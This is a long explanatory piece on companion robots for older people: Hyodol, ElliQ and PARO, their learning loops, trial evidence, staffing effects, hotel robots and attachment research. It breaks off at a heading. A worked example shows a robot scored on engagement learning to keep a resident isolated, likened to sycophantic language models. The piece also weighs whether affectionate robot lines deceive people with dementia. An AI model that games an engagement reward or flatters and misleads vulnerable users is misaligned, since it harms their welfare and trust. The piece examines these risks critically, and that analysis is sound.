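The Hyodol doll starts talking when a motion sensor above its chest detects its user moving about or going out. It also responds to touch. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* gives the example of the doll asking, "Grandmother, where have you been?" when its user strokes its head or back. It asks about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep every day, and offers songs, quizzes, exercises and religious material. Relatives and welfare centres receive the monitoring data through an app.

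The design of the robot doll Hyodol draws on behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that encourages healthy activities and reinforces them. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) explains that the doll first builds closeness with the user, then uses it to support regular meals, medicine and exercise. After a user takes her medicine, for example, Hyodol asks her to hold its hand. Users are more likely to want to please a doll they feel close to than an alarm clock that gives the same reminder.

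It is less clear how long this pull lasts. In *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed logs from 64 users over their first 60 days. In a group of 51 users, stroking, hand-holding and similar contact fell sharply within three weeks. For 49 of the 64, use of the songs, quizzes and exercises dropped steeply after five days. The logs date from 2017 to 2019, and the newer Hyodol can also hold free conversations, which might keep people interested for longer.

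### When ElliQ speaks

ElliQ sits on a table and looks more like a lamp than a person. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, has concentrated on timing. In Wessling's *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ’s core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (2025), the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, said ElliQ starts about 60% of its interactions.

To decide when to engage the user, ElliQ's software combines many signals into a confidence score, which determines how intrusive the robot is. ElliQ may turn to the user and start talking, or only flash something on its screen or switch on a light. It is supposed to stay quiet if friends are visiting or the user is busy. Its suggestions serve goals the user has set, such as getting more exercise or keeping in touch with family. If the user has not spoken to a relative for a while, ElliQ might offer a video call. It also searches its stored information about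 the user for a memory that might motivate them to act.

According to The Robot Report, Intuition Robotics combines reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices according to a reward, with rules defined by human experts. These rules let the robot act sensibly before it has any data about its user.

### The loop that picks an action

A robot that learns from its user repeats the same cycle. It estimates the current state, for instance that a resident is alone and has watched television for two hours. It then considers the actions available, such as playing music, suggesting a game or keeping quiet, and gives each a score for that state. *Context-Based Social Agent Interaction* (2025), a patent application for a conversational agent, covers this scoring step. The robot carries out the action with the highest score, observes the reaction and updates the score. A simple rule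 for the update is:

new score = old score + α × (observed result − old score)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single result changes the score.

Zweig, Keagel and colleagues (2021) describe a version of this cycle in *System and Method for Modifying an Initial Policy of an Input/Output Device*, a patent application for Intuition Robotics. The application shows what the company wanted to protect, which may differ from what ElliQ runs. In their example, a home robot starts with a rule to suggest a thinking game when its user has been alone with the television for more than two hours. A machine-learning model classifies her response as positive or negative from evidence such as a smile, a shake of the head or the words "yes, sounds great". The robot finds that she likes to watch for three hours every day, so it waits three hours before suggesting the game. It also checks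 the scene again before acting, because by then she may be in the kitchen talking to her brother.

The revised rule will annoy her less. Whether three hours of television a day is good for her does not enter into the update.

### Why the score matters

Suppose that just before lunch a robot can either chat with a resident or invite her to eat with the others. Using invented numbers, say that chatting leads to 30 minutes of engagement and adds 2 points to her welfare on some agreed scale. Inviting her to lunch leads to only 5 minutes of engagement, because she then leaves for the dining room, but it adds 6 points to her welfare.

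Suppose the robot's score is minutes of engagement, α is 0.2 and both actions start at 15. After one try of each, chatting scores 15 + 0.2 × (30 − 15) = 18 and lunch scores 15 + 0.2 × (5 − 15) = 13. From then on the robot chooses to chat, and the score for chatting climbs towards 30. The resident stays in her room, although nobody programmed the robot to isolate her. If the score is welfare instead and both actions start at 4, one try of each gives 3.6 for chatting and 4.4 for lunch, and the robot keeps inviting her to lunch.

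A designer might try to count both engagement and welfare. If each welfare point is worth w minutes of engagement, chatting scores 30 + 2w and lunch scores 5 + 6w, so lunch scores higher only if w is greater than 6.25. If the designer set w at 5, thinking this generous to welfare, the robot would still keep her in her room.

Designers may be tempted to score a robot on engagement because it can time its own conversations. Welfare is harder to measure, because the robot can't see the lunch and someone has to ask the resident how she is, perhaps days later. Her immediate reaction would also be a poor score, since she may smile at the offer of a chat and groan at the invitation to lunch, yet enjoy the lunch. A robot that learned from her smiles would stop inviting her, much as a language model can become sycophantic when its training rewards users' approval.

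Welfare points have problems too. Someone has to choose the scale, and a woman who has always preferred to eat alone would not gain 6 points from eating in a crowded dining room. A robot scored only on welfare might also pester her, so she needs to be able to refuse it regardless of the score.

It is unclear where ElliQ falls. The description of a talk about it at the Embedded Vision Summit in May 2026 refers to stepping in at the right moment to maximise engagement, but also to better health outcomes. Engagement could simply mean that the user responds to a useful suggestion. But if the software counted only responses, a game of trivia with ElliQ would count as much as a call to the user's daughter.

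### Does such comfort deceive?

In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that it is unethical to replace real company with a robot's imitation of it. On this view, Hyodol's greeting makes a woman feel that someone missed her, although nobody did. If her comfort depends on believing this, the maker has comforted her by misleading her, and someone with dementia would struggle to find out. Sharkey and Sharkey have also written about the deception of old people, and worry that children will love a robot that cannot love them back. The Sparrows also objected that robots would reduce old people's contact with other humans, including chats with the cleaner. That could happen even if nobody was deceived.

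Some healthy older adults share the philosopher's concern. Chi and colleagues note that these adults feel uneasy about being led to believe that the robots are real companions.

One reply is that people know they are pretending, and for many users this seems right. A woman who tucks her Hyodol in at night may know that it is a doll, just as someone who cries at a film knows that the characters are played by actors. But pretending requires a person to keep the truth in mind, and someone with dementia may be able to do that in the morning but not in the afternoon. Staff cannot easily tell from the way a person strokes the doll whether she is pretending.

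Another reply compares the robots to pets and dolls. Owners often credit a cat with more devotion than it has, and nobody thinks the breeder has deceived them. But a cat does have feelings, even if its owner misreads them, whereas PARO's whimper reflects a number in its software. An ordinary doll is closer to the robot, and a person with dementia may take that for a real child too. But she makes up the ordinary doll's whole story herself, whereas Hyodol's maker wrote part of its story, which Hyodol repeats whenever she touches it. A carer who plays along with an ordinary doll can also stop if the resident starts to worry about the "baby", while a robot will carry on unless its designers have planned for this.

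Makers can also tell users what the robot is. Skuler said that ElliQ reminds its users "all the time" that it is an AI, partly because he thinks this is ethically right. A user who remembers the reminder is mostly not deceived, though it may not change how she feels. Sharkey and Sharkey describe research in which 60 children aged five to 13 met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The children thought of the robots as possible friends, and did not seem to change their minds when the researchers showed them how the machines worked.

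Disclosure is weakest for a person who cannot remember it. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that someone with Alzheimer's may soon forget that a robot is present, and speak as if he were alone or with a friend. Telling him once, when the robot arrives, achieves very little. Telling him every ten minutes would be honest, but it could confuse or upset him, and it would interrupt the comfort the robot is there to provide. His family and the staff can remember the disclosure for him. Better still, someone can ask him early in the illness whether he would want such a robot later. Some people will say no, and a carer may later face a man who refused the robot but now smiles at it. His past and present wishes then conflict, as they did for the woman who always refused sedatives.

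The charge applies to some features more than others. Warm fur and a prompt purr can soothe someone who has no view about what she is holding, but "Where have you been?" comforts her only if she believes someone wondered where she was. For people who cannot keep the disclosure in mind, makers could keep the warmth and quick responses, drop the lines about missing them, and have the robot answer truthfully if they ask whether it is real. This would make Hyodol less effective at getting a user to take her medicine, because its affectionate grandchild persona is part of what persuades her.

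## What have these robots achieved in care homes and hotels?

Researchers can test whether PARO's movements and sounds help residents by giving some of them the same seal with its robotic features switched off.

### A robot seal, on and off

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, made this comparison among 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes around Brisbane, Australia. They randomised whole homes rather than individuals, because residents of the same home might have handled each other's seals. They gave 138 residents a working PARO and 140 a switched-off one, and the other 137 continued with their usual care.

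Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant followed a short script to hand over the seal, left the resident alone with it and returned after 15 minutes. According to Moyle and colleagues, a person had helped residents engage with the robot in all earlier PARO studies, which made it hard to tell whether residents were responding to the seal or to the person.

Coders watched videos of the residents and timed how long they looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire on each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other about 56% of the time.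 At 0.6, this rises to about 66%.

| Outcome over ten weeks | PARO against switched-off PARO | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable |
| Talking | 0.29 more | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 more |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 less |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation in the staff questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

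PARO's movements and sounds drew more attention from residents, but over the ten weeks they did not clearly make residents happier or calmer than a switched-off seal did. Compared with residents in usual care, both the PARO group and the group with the switched-off seal spent less time with a neutral expression, by about the same amount. The estimate for pleasure leaned towards the working robot, and the trial could not rule out that the motors modestly improve mood.

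The comparison with usual care is harder to interpret. Residents in both seal groups had someone visit them up to 30 times to hand over the seal, while those in usual care had neither the seal nor the visits. Some of PARO's small advantage over usual care may come from the visits.

PARO's advantage over usual care in the pleasure residents showed also shrank, from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 by week five and 0.35 by week ten. It beat the switched-off seal on pleasure only in week one. But in week ten, residents still looked at the working seal much more than at the switched-off one. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found little sign of lasting benefit. The Hyodol logs showed a similar early drop in use.

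In weeks one and five, residents in the PARO seal group showed slightly more anger than those receiving usual care. Judging from the videos, a few residents seemed angry because the seal had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or someone had taken it away. They did not seem angry with the seal itself.

The staff questionnaire was a weak test because many carers did not complete it, and the published score changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents. The videos are better evidence. Each coder scored videos from only one group, to avoid comparing groups, so a coder with unusual standards could have shifted that group's results. However, checks showed that the coders agreed very closely, so this is less of a worry.

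Moyle and colleagues concluded that a care home with little money could use a soft toy. They also said PARO should not replace staff time and should fill periods when staff are busy elsewhere.

### What the pooled trials mean for the next care home

One trial in one part of Australia cannot show how PARO would do elsewhere, let alone how other robots would. In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) gathered 34 randomised trials published between 2015 and 2024, with 2,476 participants ranging from care-home residents to children in hospital. They expressed effects as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples, and a positive g means the robot did better.

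| Outcome | Trials | People | g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |

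Kim and Jeon found a statistically significant average benefit only for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as the anxiety, apathy and delusions that often come with dementia. They also pooled trials on stress and pain, and on social skills in autistic children, but neither result was significant.

The confidence interval concerns the average effect across settings. A manager who is thinking of buying a robot needs to know what it would do in her own home, and for that she should look at the prediction interval. Its formula adds the variation between settings to the uncertainty about the average:

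prediction interval = g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effect across settings, SE is the standard error of the average effect, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer trials. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, τ² is 0.088, SE is about 0.158 (calculated from the confidence interval), and t for six trials is 2.57. This gives 0.44 ± 2.57 × √(0.088 + 0.025), or 0.44 ± 0.86, which matches the published range of −0.42 to 1.30.

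The robot might therefore help a great deal in the next home, do nothing or make symptoms worse. If the model behind the interval is right, the true effect in a new home has about a one in eight chance of being negative and about a three in four chance of exceeding 0.2. Many managers would accept those odds for a cheap toy with few side effects, but might hesitate over a robot that costs thousands.

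More trials would narrow the prediction interval only up to a point. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, and it stayed at 0.44 with the same variation between settings, the interval would still run from about −0.14 to 1.02. To narrow it further, they would have to find out which homes and residents benefit.

The average is not robust, because it lost statistical significance in five of six cases when Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time. In one of those trials, an American study of PARO by Petersen and colleagues, the table and abstract show anxiety scores increasing in the robot group, but the conclusion describes a decrease. Kim and Jeon counted the change as an improvement. Without this trial, the pooled effect is 0.40 and no longer significant.

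The label "neuropsychiatric symptoms" is also imprecise. For three of the six trials, the scores came from scales for agitation or anxiety. Kim and Jeon used the same three scales again in their pooled analysis of agitation, so the two rows of the table overlap. The review also attributes a null result on agitation to a Hong Kong trial, but the numbers match those of Moyle and colleagues.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), appears to reach the opposite result. It found that robots significantly reduced agitation, by 0.36, but not neuropsychiatric symptoms, where the estimate was only 0.09 in the robots' favour. The agitation estimate is close to Kim and Jeon's 0.32, and the conclusions differ mainly because Kim and Jeon used a more cautious statistical method that widens the interval when there are few trials.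 The results for neuropsychiatric symptoms differ largely because Fan and colleagues did not include the three trials with agitation and anxiety scales in that pool.

Fan and colleagues also pooled data from armbands that residents wore in two trials. Residents with a robot spent about half an hour less lying down during the day. Armband data avoid a bias that can affect carers' ratings of mood, since carers usually know which residents have a robot. But this was the only significant result among eight measures of sleep and activity, so it could be due to chance.

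Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 trials as having a low risk of bias, partly because residents can tell whether a robot is moving. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for the rest, and they do not support routine use.

Reviewers agree more about the residents' immediate reactions. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (Romeo, Conti and Di Nuovo, 2025) compared 16 reviews and found the most consistent benefits in emotional response and social interaction. It counted only the direction of each result, so a tiny benefit weighed as much as a large one. Still, the findings fit the Australian trial, in which PARO did best at getting people to look and talk.

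Simple robots have done as well as elaborate ones. The largest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms in Kim and Jeon's pool, 1.05, came from a British trial of Joy for All pets, which are much simpler than PARO. That trial was small, so the figure is uncertain. In a Spanish nursing home, residents who did therapy sessions with the humanoid NAO became less apathetic than the control group, but had worse delusions and lower scores on a test of mental state, according to *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials. Each group had about 30 people and the trial used many scales, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason to measure harm as well as benefit.

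### Loneliness

Makers of companion robots often promise to reduce loneliness. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) pooled 19 studies with a total of 1,083 older adults and found an average effect of −0.59, where a negative number means less loneliness.

Eleven of the 19 studies had no control group. They measured loneliness before and after people got a robot. People might have reported less loneliness even without the robot, because a researcher visited, because they joined the study at a low point, or because they wanted to be polite. Six of the studies also tested voice assistants, including Amazon's Alexa, some of which have no robot body.

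The effect was larger, at −0.878, in the eight studies with control groups, where one would expect it to be smaller. The published table gives its 95% confidence interval as −1.71 to 0.042, which cannot be right, because that range includes zero while the table's p-value of 0.042 counts as significant. The interval should be symmetrical around −0.878, which puts the upper limit at about −0.046. A missing minus sign would explain the misprint, since −0.042 fits after allowing for rounding. The corrected interval only just excludes zero.

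Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that more rigorous designs better capture the true effect, but a few unusual studies may instead have pulled the average up. In a Turkish hospital, 18 patients with a robotic cat reported a far larger drop in loneliness than people in most other studies. The variance between the controlled studies was also very high, at about 1.0, compared with 0.04 for the uncontrolled ones. A prediction interval for the controlled studies, calculated as above, would run from roughly −3.4 to 1.6, which is too wide to guide a decision.

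There were also signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash urge caution about these signs, arguing that a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier. That may explain why no study found serious harm, but not why small studies that found no effect would be missing.

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran a more careful test in and around Tokyo with 73 lonely people over 65 who lived alone. A randomly chosen half had a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, at home for four weeks, and the rest had no robot until the study ended. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and all but four were women.

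Average loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) was less than half of the 7 points that the researchers had taken as meaningful before the trial. Psychological wellbeing also improved slightly, but depression did not clearly change.

When someone spoke to BOCCO emo, the robot sent the recording to a trained person, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to read aloud. The trial therefore tested the robot and its human operators together. The operators worked in shifts at all hours, and relatives could send messages too. Each participant averaged between five and six exchanges a day.

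Murayama and Takase think the findings probably extend to robots that talk without a human operator, because people who use such robots describe similar experiences. But some of their participants said the conversations felt authentic because humans had written the replies. A trial that compared human operators with a language model, both speaking through the same robot, could settle this. Without that comparison, Murayama and Takase's trial supports only the modest claim that lonely people feel somewhat better when someone answers them, even through a machine.

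### Taking the robot away

Researchers can also learn what a robot does by removing it. A trial of Kabochan, a child-like companion robot, included 103 nursing-home residents with dementia, 52 with the robot and 51 without. The researchers alternated periods with and without the robot and assessed residents every eight weeks for 32 weeks. If symptoms improve with the robot, worsen without it and improve again when it is brought back, ordinary change over time is an unlikely explanation.

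Chan, Ng and Liu (2026) report in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* that carers were significantly less distressed by the residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms at week 16, but that the symptoms had returned by week 24, after the researchers had withdrawn the robot. Chan and colleagues see this as a sign that the robot helped to cause the improvement.

That is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but carers knew when the robot was present. If they expected it to help, their distress could have fallen when it arrived and risen when it was taken away, even if the residents hadn't changed. According to Kim and Jeon, the Kabochan trial found no significant difference in depression or cognition. Its result also means a home would need to keep the robot for the benefit to last, as the Australian results suggest for PARO.

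Robots may be more useful for specific exercises than for general company. In one trial that Chan and colleagues describe, 66 people with mild to moderate dementia took part in a programme with the robot PIO. The PIO group gained 3.9 points on a 30-point test of thinking and memory, while the control group barely changed. Depression did not improve significantly more in the PIO group than in the control group. In two other trials, memory or brain training from a robot had similar results to training from a person or usual care. Robots could therefore be useful for repetitive drills, though these two trials may have been too small to detect a difference.

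### Robots with language models

Most of this evidence concerns robots with scripts, simple dialogue rules or no speech. Robots that use foundation models might do better, because they can follow a resident's story instead of steering her back to a menu. In the geriatric day-care unit where a language model reduced a robot's misunderstandings, people's ratings of its usability also rose sharply, from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. These ratings don't measure whether people slept better or felt less lonely.

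Only eight of the 40 studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed used language models or other generative AI, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All eight appeared between 2024 and 2026. Systems with language models increased the length of conversations 18-fold, but a resident may talk to a robot for an hour because it interests her or because nobody else has visited. Chan and colleagues found no sufficiently large trial comparing these systems with usual care.

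Clinical evidence will always trail the technology somewhat, because a trial takes a year or two to run and publish. Today's robots may well be much better than those in the trials, but there is little sign so far that more advanced technology has brought larger benefits. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant link between a study's publication year and the robot's effect on loneliness, although their search ended in October 2024, too early to include many robots with language models.

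### What happens to the staff

Care homes say they buy robots because they are short of staff, so a robot that saved work could be worth having even if residents were no better off. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied this in Japan, where the government has promoted care robots for years. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021) compares nursing homes in areas with different subsidies for robots. A home does not choose its local subsidy, so the comparison helps separate the effect of robots from that of good management. The economists found that robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to retain staff. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which they thought consistent with a lighter burden of care.

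The same team later followed homes over time in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). Again, homes that adopted robots tended to have more staff and to keep them longer. They also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. These later findings are associations, and a home that is growing or well run may be more likely both to buy robots and to care for people well. Employment was most strongly linked to monitoring robots, such as sensors that alert staff when someone is getting out of bed, so the results are a poor guide to companion robots.

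For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork at a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots: Hug, which lifts people, the humanoid Pepper, and PARO. Carers soon stopped using Hug because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but a staff member had to stand beside it and repeat its instructions so that residents would follow. PARO was more popular, but staff had to watch it too. One resident kept trying to pull off its fur, and another would not eat or go to bed without it. Wright concluded that the robots added to the staff's work.

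Wright's findings and the economists' conflict less than they seem to. A bed sensor saves a night carer from walking the corridor to check on sleeping residents, while Pepper adds to her work because she has to look after it too. The economists also counted employees, and a home might hire more people because its robots create work, so a rise in staff numbers isn't enough to show that robots saved time.

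The therapy sessions that look most promising also need staff. Kim and Jeon suggest sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week for at least ten weeks, with a trained person present. In a home with 20 residents, three half-hour individual sessions a week would take 30 hours of staff time, which is most of a full-time job. Groups of five would reduce this to six hours. Leaving residents alone with the robot, as in the Australian trial, would take much less staff time, but someone would still have to deliver and collect the robot 60 times a week and clean its fur.

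A home can justify those hours if it treats the robot as an activity, like a music session, and compares it with other activities, but it can't also count them as savings. Many robot makers obscure this distinction in their announcements by promising that the same machine will give residents better company and carers less work.

### Do robots replace human care?

Critics such as the Sparrows fear that robots will leave care home residents with less human company. This could happen without any manager intending it. If a robot keeps a resident quiet, a busy carer will go to someone who is calling out, and after a few months the quiet resident may see people only when she needs washing. Managers may then treat her reduced contact as normal when they set the next budget.

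Defenders reply that critics compare the robot with a kind and unhurried carer who isn't available. The Australian trial partly supports this. Outside the sessions, residents showed little engagement with anything and, according to Moyle and colleagues, were mostly sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep. For many of them, the 15-minute sessions with the robot seal replaced time when they would have been doing little.

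The reply is weaker over the longer term, because the number of available carers depends partly on what homes and governments choose to do. A home that spends money on robots has less to spend on wages, and a government that expects robots to fill the gap may do less to make care work attractive. If robots make the shortage easier to bear, they could also reduce the pressure to fix low pay and heavy workloads.

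Researchers have so far found little evidence that the robots replace staff or human contact. The Japanese care homes with robots did not employ fewer people. In the Tokyo trial, people with BOCCO emo saw or phoned friends and relatives as often as before, about 37 times a month. But the trial lasted only four weeks, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss or gain of seven contacts a month.

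Neither finding resolves the critics' main worry, because a home can keep all its carers while each resident gets fewer minutes of conversation, and staff records would not show the change. To test this, researchers could randomly assign homes to have robots or not, then time how long people spend with each resident over a year or more. They should count bodily care separately from talk, because a robot that turns patients in bed could free carers to chat but could also remove one of the few occasions when they do. Kim and Jeon found no evidence good enough to pool on sustained use, cost-effectiveness or homes' readiness.

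The danger also depends on the task. If a robot takes dirty linen to the laundry, residents lose little unless they enjoyed chatting with the person who collected it. A robot that provides conversation takes on a task that critics want people to keep doing. A home could reduce the risk by planning in advance for carers to spend the saved time with residents, and checking every few months that they do.

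### Robots in hotels

Hotels have tested whether robots could run most of the service. The Henn na Hotel opened in 2015 at a theme park in Nagasaki Prefecture, Japan, with robots to staff reception and handle luggage, and a talking doll in each room. By early 2019 it had removed more than half of its 243 robots, as Alastair Gale and Takashi Mochizuki reported in *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* in The Wall Street Journal.

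The robots failed at ordinary tasks. The doll mistook a guest's snoring for a request and repeatedly woke him to say it had not understood. Robot dinosaurs greeted people at the desk, but staff had to photocopy foreign guests' passports. The luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's 100 or so rooms, and broke down in rain or snow. Employees had to deal with the complaints and do the robots' work, much as Wright saw carers do with Pepper.

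Part of the attraction was novelty, and a hotel can profit from that even when the service is clumsy. A family may book a night because a robot dinosaur works at reception. But business travellers who come every month have already seen it and want to check in quickly.

Researchers disagree about whether service robots should resemble people. Markus Blut and colleagues, in *Understanding Anthropomorphism in Service Provision* (2021), pooled studies of physical robots, chatbots and other AI, and found that people were generally more willing to use those that seemed more human, though this doesn't show that guests are more satisfied after a stay. Martin Mende and colleagues, in *Service Robots Rising* (2019), found in experiments that humanoid robots could make customers uncomfortable, and that customers compensated, for example by eating more.

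A human shape can also make people more dissatisfied with a robot's mistakes. In *To Err Is Human(-oid)* (2021), Sungwoo Choi, Anna Mattila and Lisa Bolton found that people were more dissatisfied when a humanoid handled a service badly than when a plainer robot did, because they had expected warmth from the humanoid. A sincere apology from the humanoid could reduce their dissatisfaction, but it worked less well from the plainer robot. The right choice for a hotel may depend on the job, since a friendly face could help at a welcome desk but adds little to a wheeled cabinet that delivers towels.

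Hotels seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since the current fleets at Hunguest and the two Singapore hotels mainly clean and carry. These tasks have a clear end, and a guest can get her towels without talking to the machine. Pudu's planned hotel near Shenzhen returns to the wider ambition, with more capable robots than those of 2015. There are no independent results yet from either Pudu's hotel or the Singapore hotels on costs, repairs, complaints or hours of staff time.

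### A guest's rating and a resident's year

Robots in hotels and care homes may use the same software, but their operators get very different feedback. A hotel robot serves many people for a few minutes each, and some rate it straight away, so small improvements are easy to find. An experimenter needs about 400 people in each of two groups to have a reasonable chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A hotel whose robots made 200 rated deliveries a day to different guests, half with one greeting and half with another, would have enough ratings in four days.

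A study would need 40 care homes with 20 residents each to reach 800 people, and in practice more, because residents of one home share staff and routines and so tend to have similar results. Researchers would then have to wait weeks or months for the outcome. During that time residents fall ill, change medicines, lose friends and die, and any of these can affect residents' mood more than a robot does.

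Ratings also come from different people in hotels and care homes. A hotel guest can judge whether the towels arrived, and she can book elsewhere next time if she dislikes the robot. A care home resident with advanced dementia usually can't move out, and she may be unable to rate anything, so a carer or relative has to answer for her, and the carer may prefer the robot that keeps her quietest.

Quick ratings from hotel guests are still a good guide to quick services. Late towels are a failure even if the guest forgives them, and a five-minute chat at reception has few lasting consequences. A pleasant moment also matters in a care home, especially to a resident who will not remember it. But it takes months to judge whether a resident eats properly, sleeps through the night and still sees her friends, and a robot's cheerful greeting may have little effect on any of these.

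Hotel guests who stay for two nights also meet the robot only while it is new to them. In the Australian trial, PARO, a robot seal, gave residents more pleasure than a switched-off one in the first week, but by the fifth week the advantage was no longer clear. A company that tuned a robot on hotel ratings would be choosing what works best in the first few days, whereas a care-home resident may live with that robot for years.

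## Do people form bonds with care robots?

A resident who lives with a robot for years may greet it every morning and call it her friend. To find out whether she has bonded with it, a researcher would also need to know things like whom she turns to when she is frightened and whether she would be just as happy with another robot of the same model.

Few studies have checked whether people form bonds with care robots. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a review, reports that some people with dementia "formed a strong bond and attachment" with their robotic pets, but people use such words readily. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, point out that owners of robot vacuum cleaners name their machines and give them a gender. They also discuss Mitchell and Jeon's 2025 review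 of 30 studies of attachment to robots. All 30 used subjective measures, including a questionnaire about romantic love and a scale for rapport in customer service.

### What makes a tie an attachment

The psychologist Mary Ainsworth listed five criteria for an affectional bond:

- it lasts;
- it is to one particular individual, whom nobody else can replace;
- it matters emotionally;
- the person wants to stay close to the other or keep in contact;
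- involuntary separation distresses her.

An affectional bond is an attachment only if it also gives a person security, both as a refuge in distress and as a base for exploring. A woman may love her bridge partner of thirty years and grieve when the partner moves away, but if she always rings her daughter after a fall, the daughter is her attachment figure.

John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, thought of attachment as a control system, like a thermostat. It monitors whether a protective figure is available and prompts the person to seek that figure out when they feel too insecure. Tiredness, illness, pain and hunger can trigger this, as can danger, so there are many chances to observe it in a care home.

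An early study found that infants did not reliably become attached to the person who did most of their routine care, so the hours a resident spends with a robot are poor evidence of attachment.

Attachment figures do not have to be human, either. People use their pets as a source of security, and some psychologists argue that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment. A person could likewise become attached to a robot, whether or not the robot can form attachments itself.

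Khan and Blagrove distinguish attachment from an affective social bond. They define the bond as a lasting preference for a particular partner who measurably regulates the person's emotional and bodily state. For example, holding a partner's hand reduces the brain's response to a threat, but holding a stranger's hand does not.

### Four questions about one person and one robot

Khan and Blagrove propose a procedure for determining which of these relationships, if any, a study has found. The first step is to check whether there is a tie at all. The relationship has to last after the robot's novelty wears off, which takes at least a few weeks, and the person has to say that it matters to her. She must seek the robot's company voluntarily, so using it only because it dispenses her pills doesn't count. She must also be distressed by a real interruption rather than an imagined one.

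Most studies are too short to show whether people form lasting bonds with care robots. Of the 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review, 16 lasted less than a day and only five lasted two months or longer. A rare exception is *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, which describes five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. After 18 months with the small talking robot RoBoHoN, four wanted to continue. This is good evidence that their interest lasted, but it doesn't show that they would be distressed without the robot.

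The next step is to test whether the tie is selective. The person needs an alternative she could have preferred, ideally a physically identical robot, so that the two differ only in the history she shares with her own. If the alternative is slower or looks different, she may simply be choosing the better machine. Researchers could leave her with both robots and time how long she spends with each, as biologists do when they test whether a prairie vole prefers its partner to a stranger. The test is easier to run with robots because researchers can make two identical robots and copy one's history into the other, which they can't do with voles.

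Khan and Blagrove then ask what the robot regulates in the person's body. It might dampen her stress response, which researchers can measure through the hormone cortisol, heart rate or sweating. It might also reduce pain or help her sleep. A study should compare her state with her robot, without it, with an identical robot and, where it makes sense, with an inanimate object. One regulating effect is enough if it depends on her own robot.

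This requirement is stricter than the one some researchers use for animals, where a preference for one partner can be enough. Khan and Blagrove add it because a robot that remembers a person's name and stories can easily make a relationship look selective. They argue that such a persona cannot produce a bodily response that depends on one specific robot. That seems too confident, because if a woman believes that a robot is her old companion, the belief alone could slow her pulse. Bodily measurements avoid the problem of people telling researchers what they want to hear, but they cannot rule out the effects of clever design.

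The remaining question is whether the robot provides security. It is a safe haven only if the person goes to it when something frightens her. Becoming calmer because it is nearby is regulation. To test for a secure base, Khan and Blagrove adapt an experiment on dogs. A person works on a very hard puzzle with her own robot absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging, and also with an identical robot that stays silent. If her robot is a secure base, she will keep trying longer when it is in the room, whether or not it speaks, but the identical robot will make no difference.

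The answers lead to one of six classifications.

| What the study has established | Classification |
|---|---|
| A tie, selectivity and security | Attachment |
| A tie, selectivity and regulation | Affective social bond |
| A tie and selectivity | Affiliative preference |
| A tie only | Affectional tie |
| Regulation, but not selectivity | Non-specific regulation |
| No tie | No relationship to classify |

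A study can also report that it did not test a question, which prevents readers from mistaking a missing test for a negative result.

### What the studies establish

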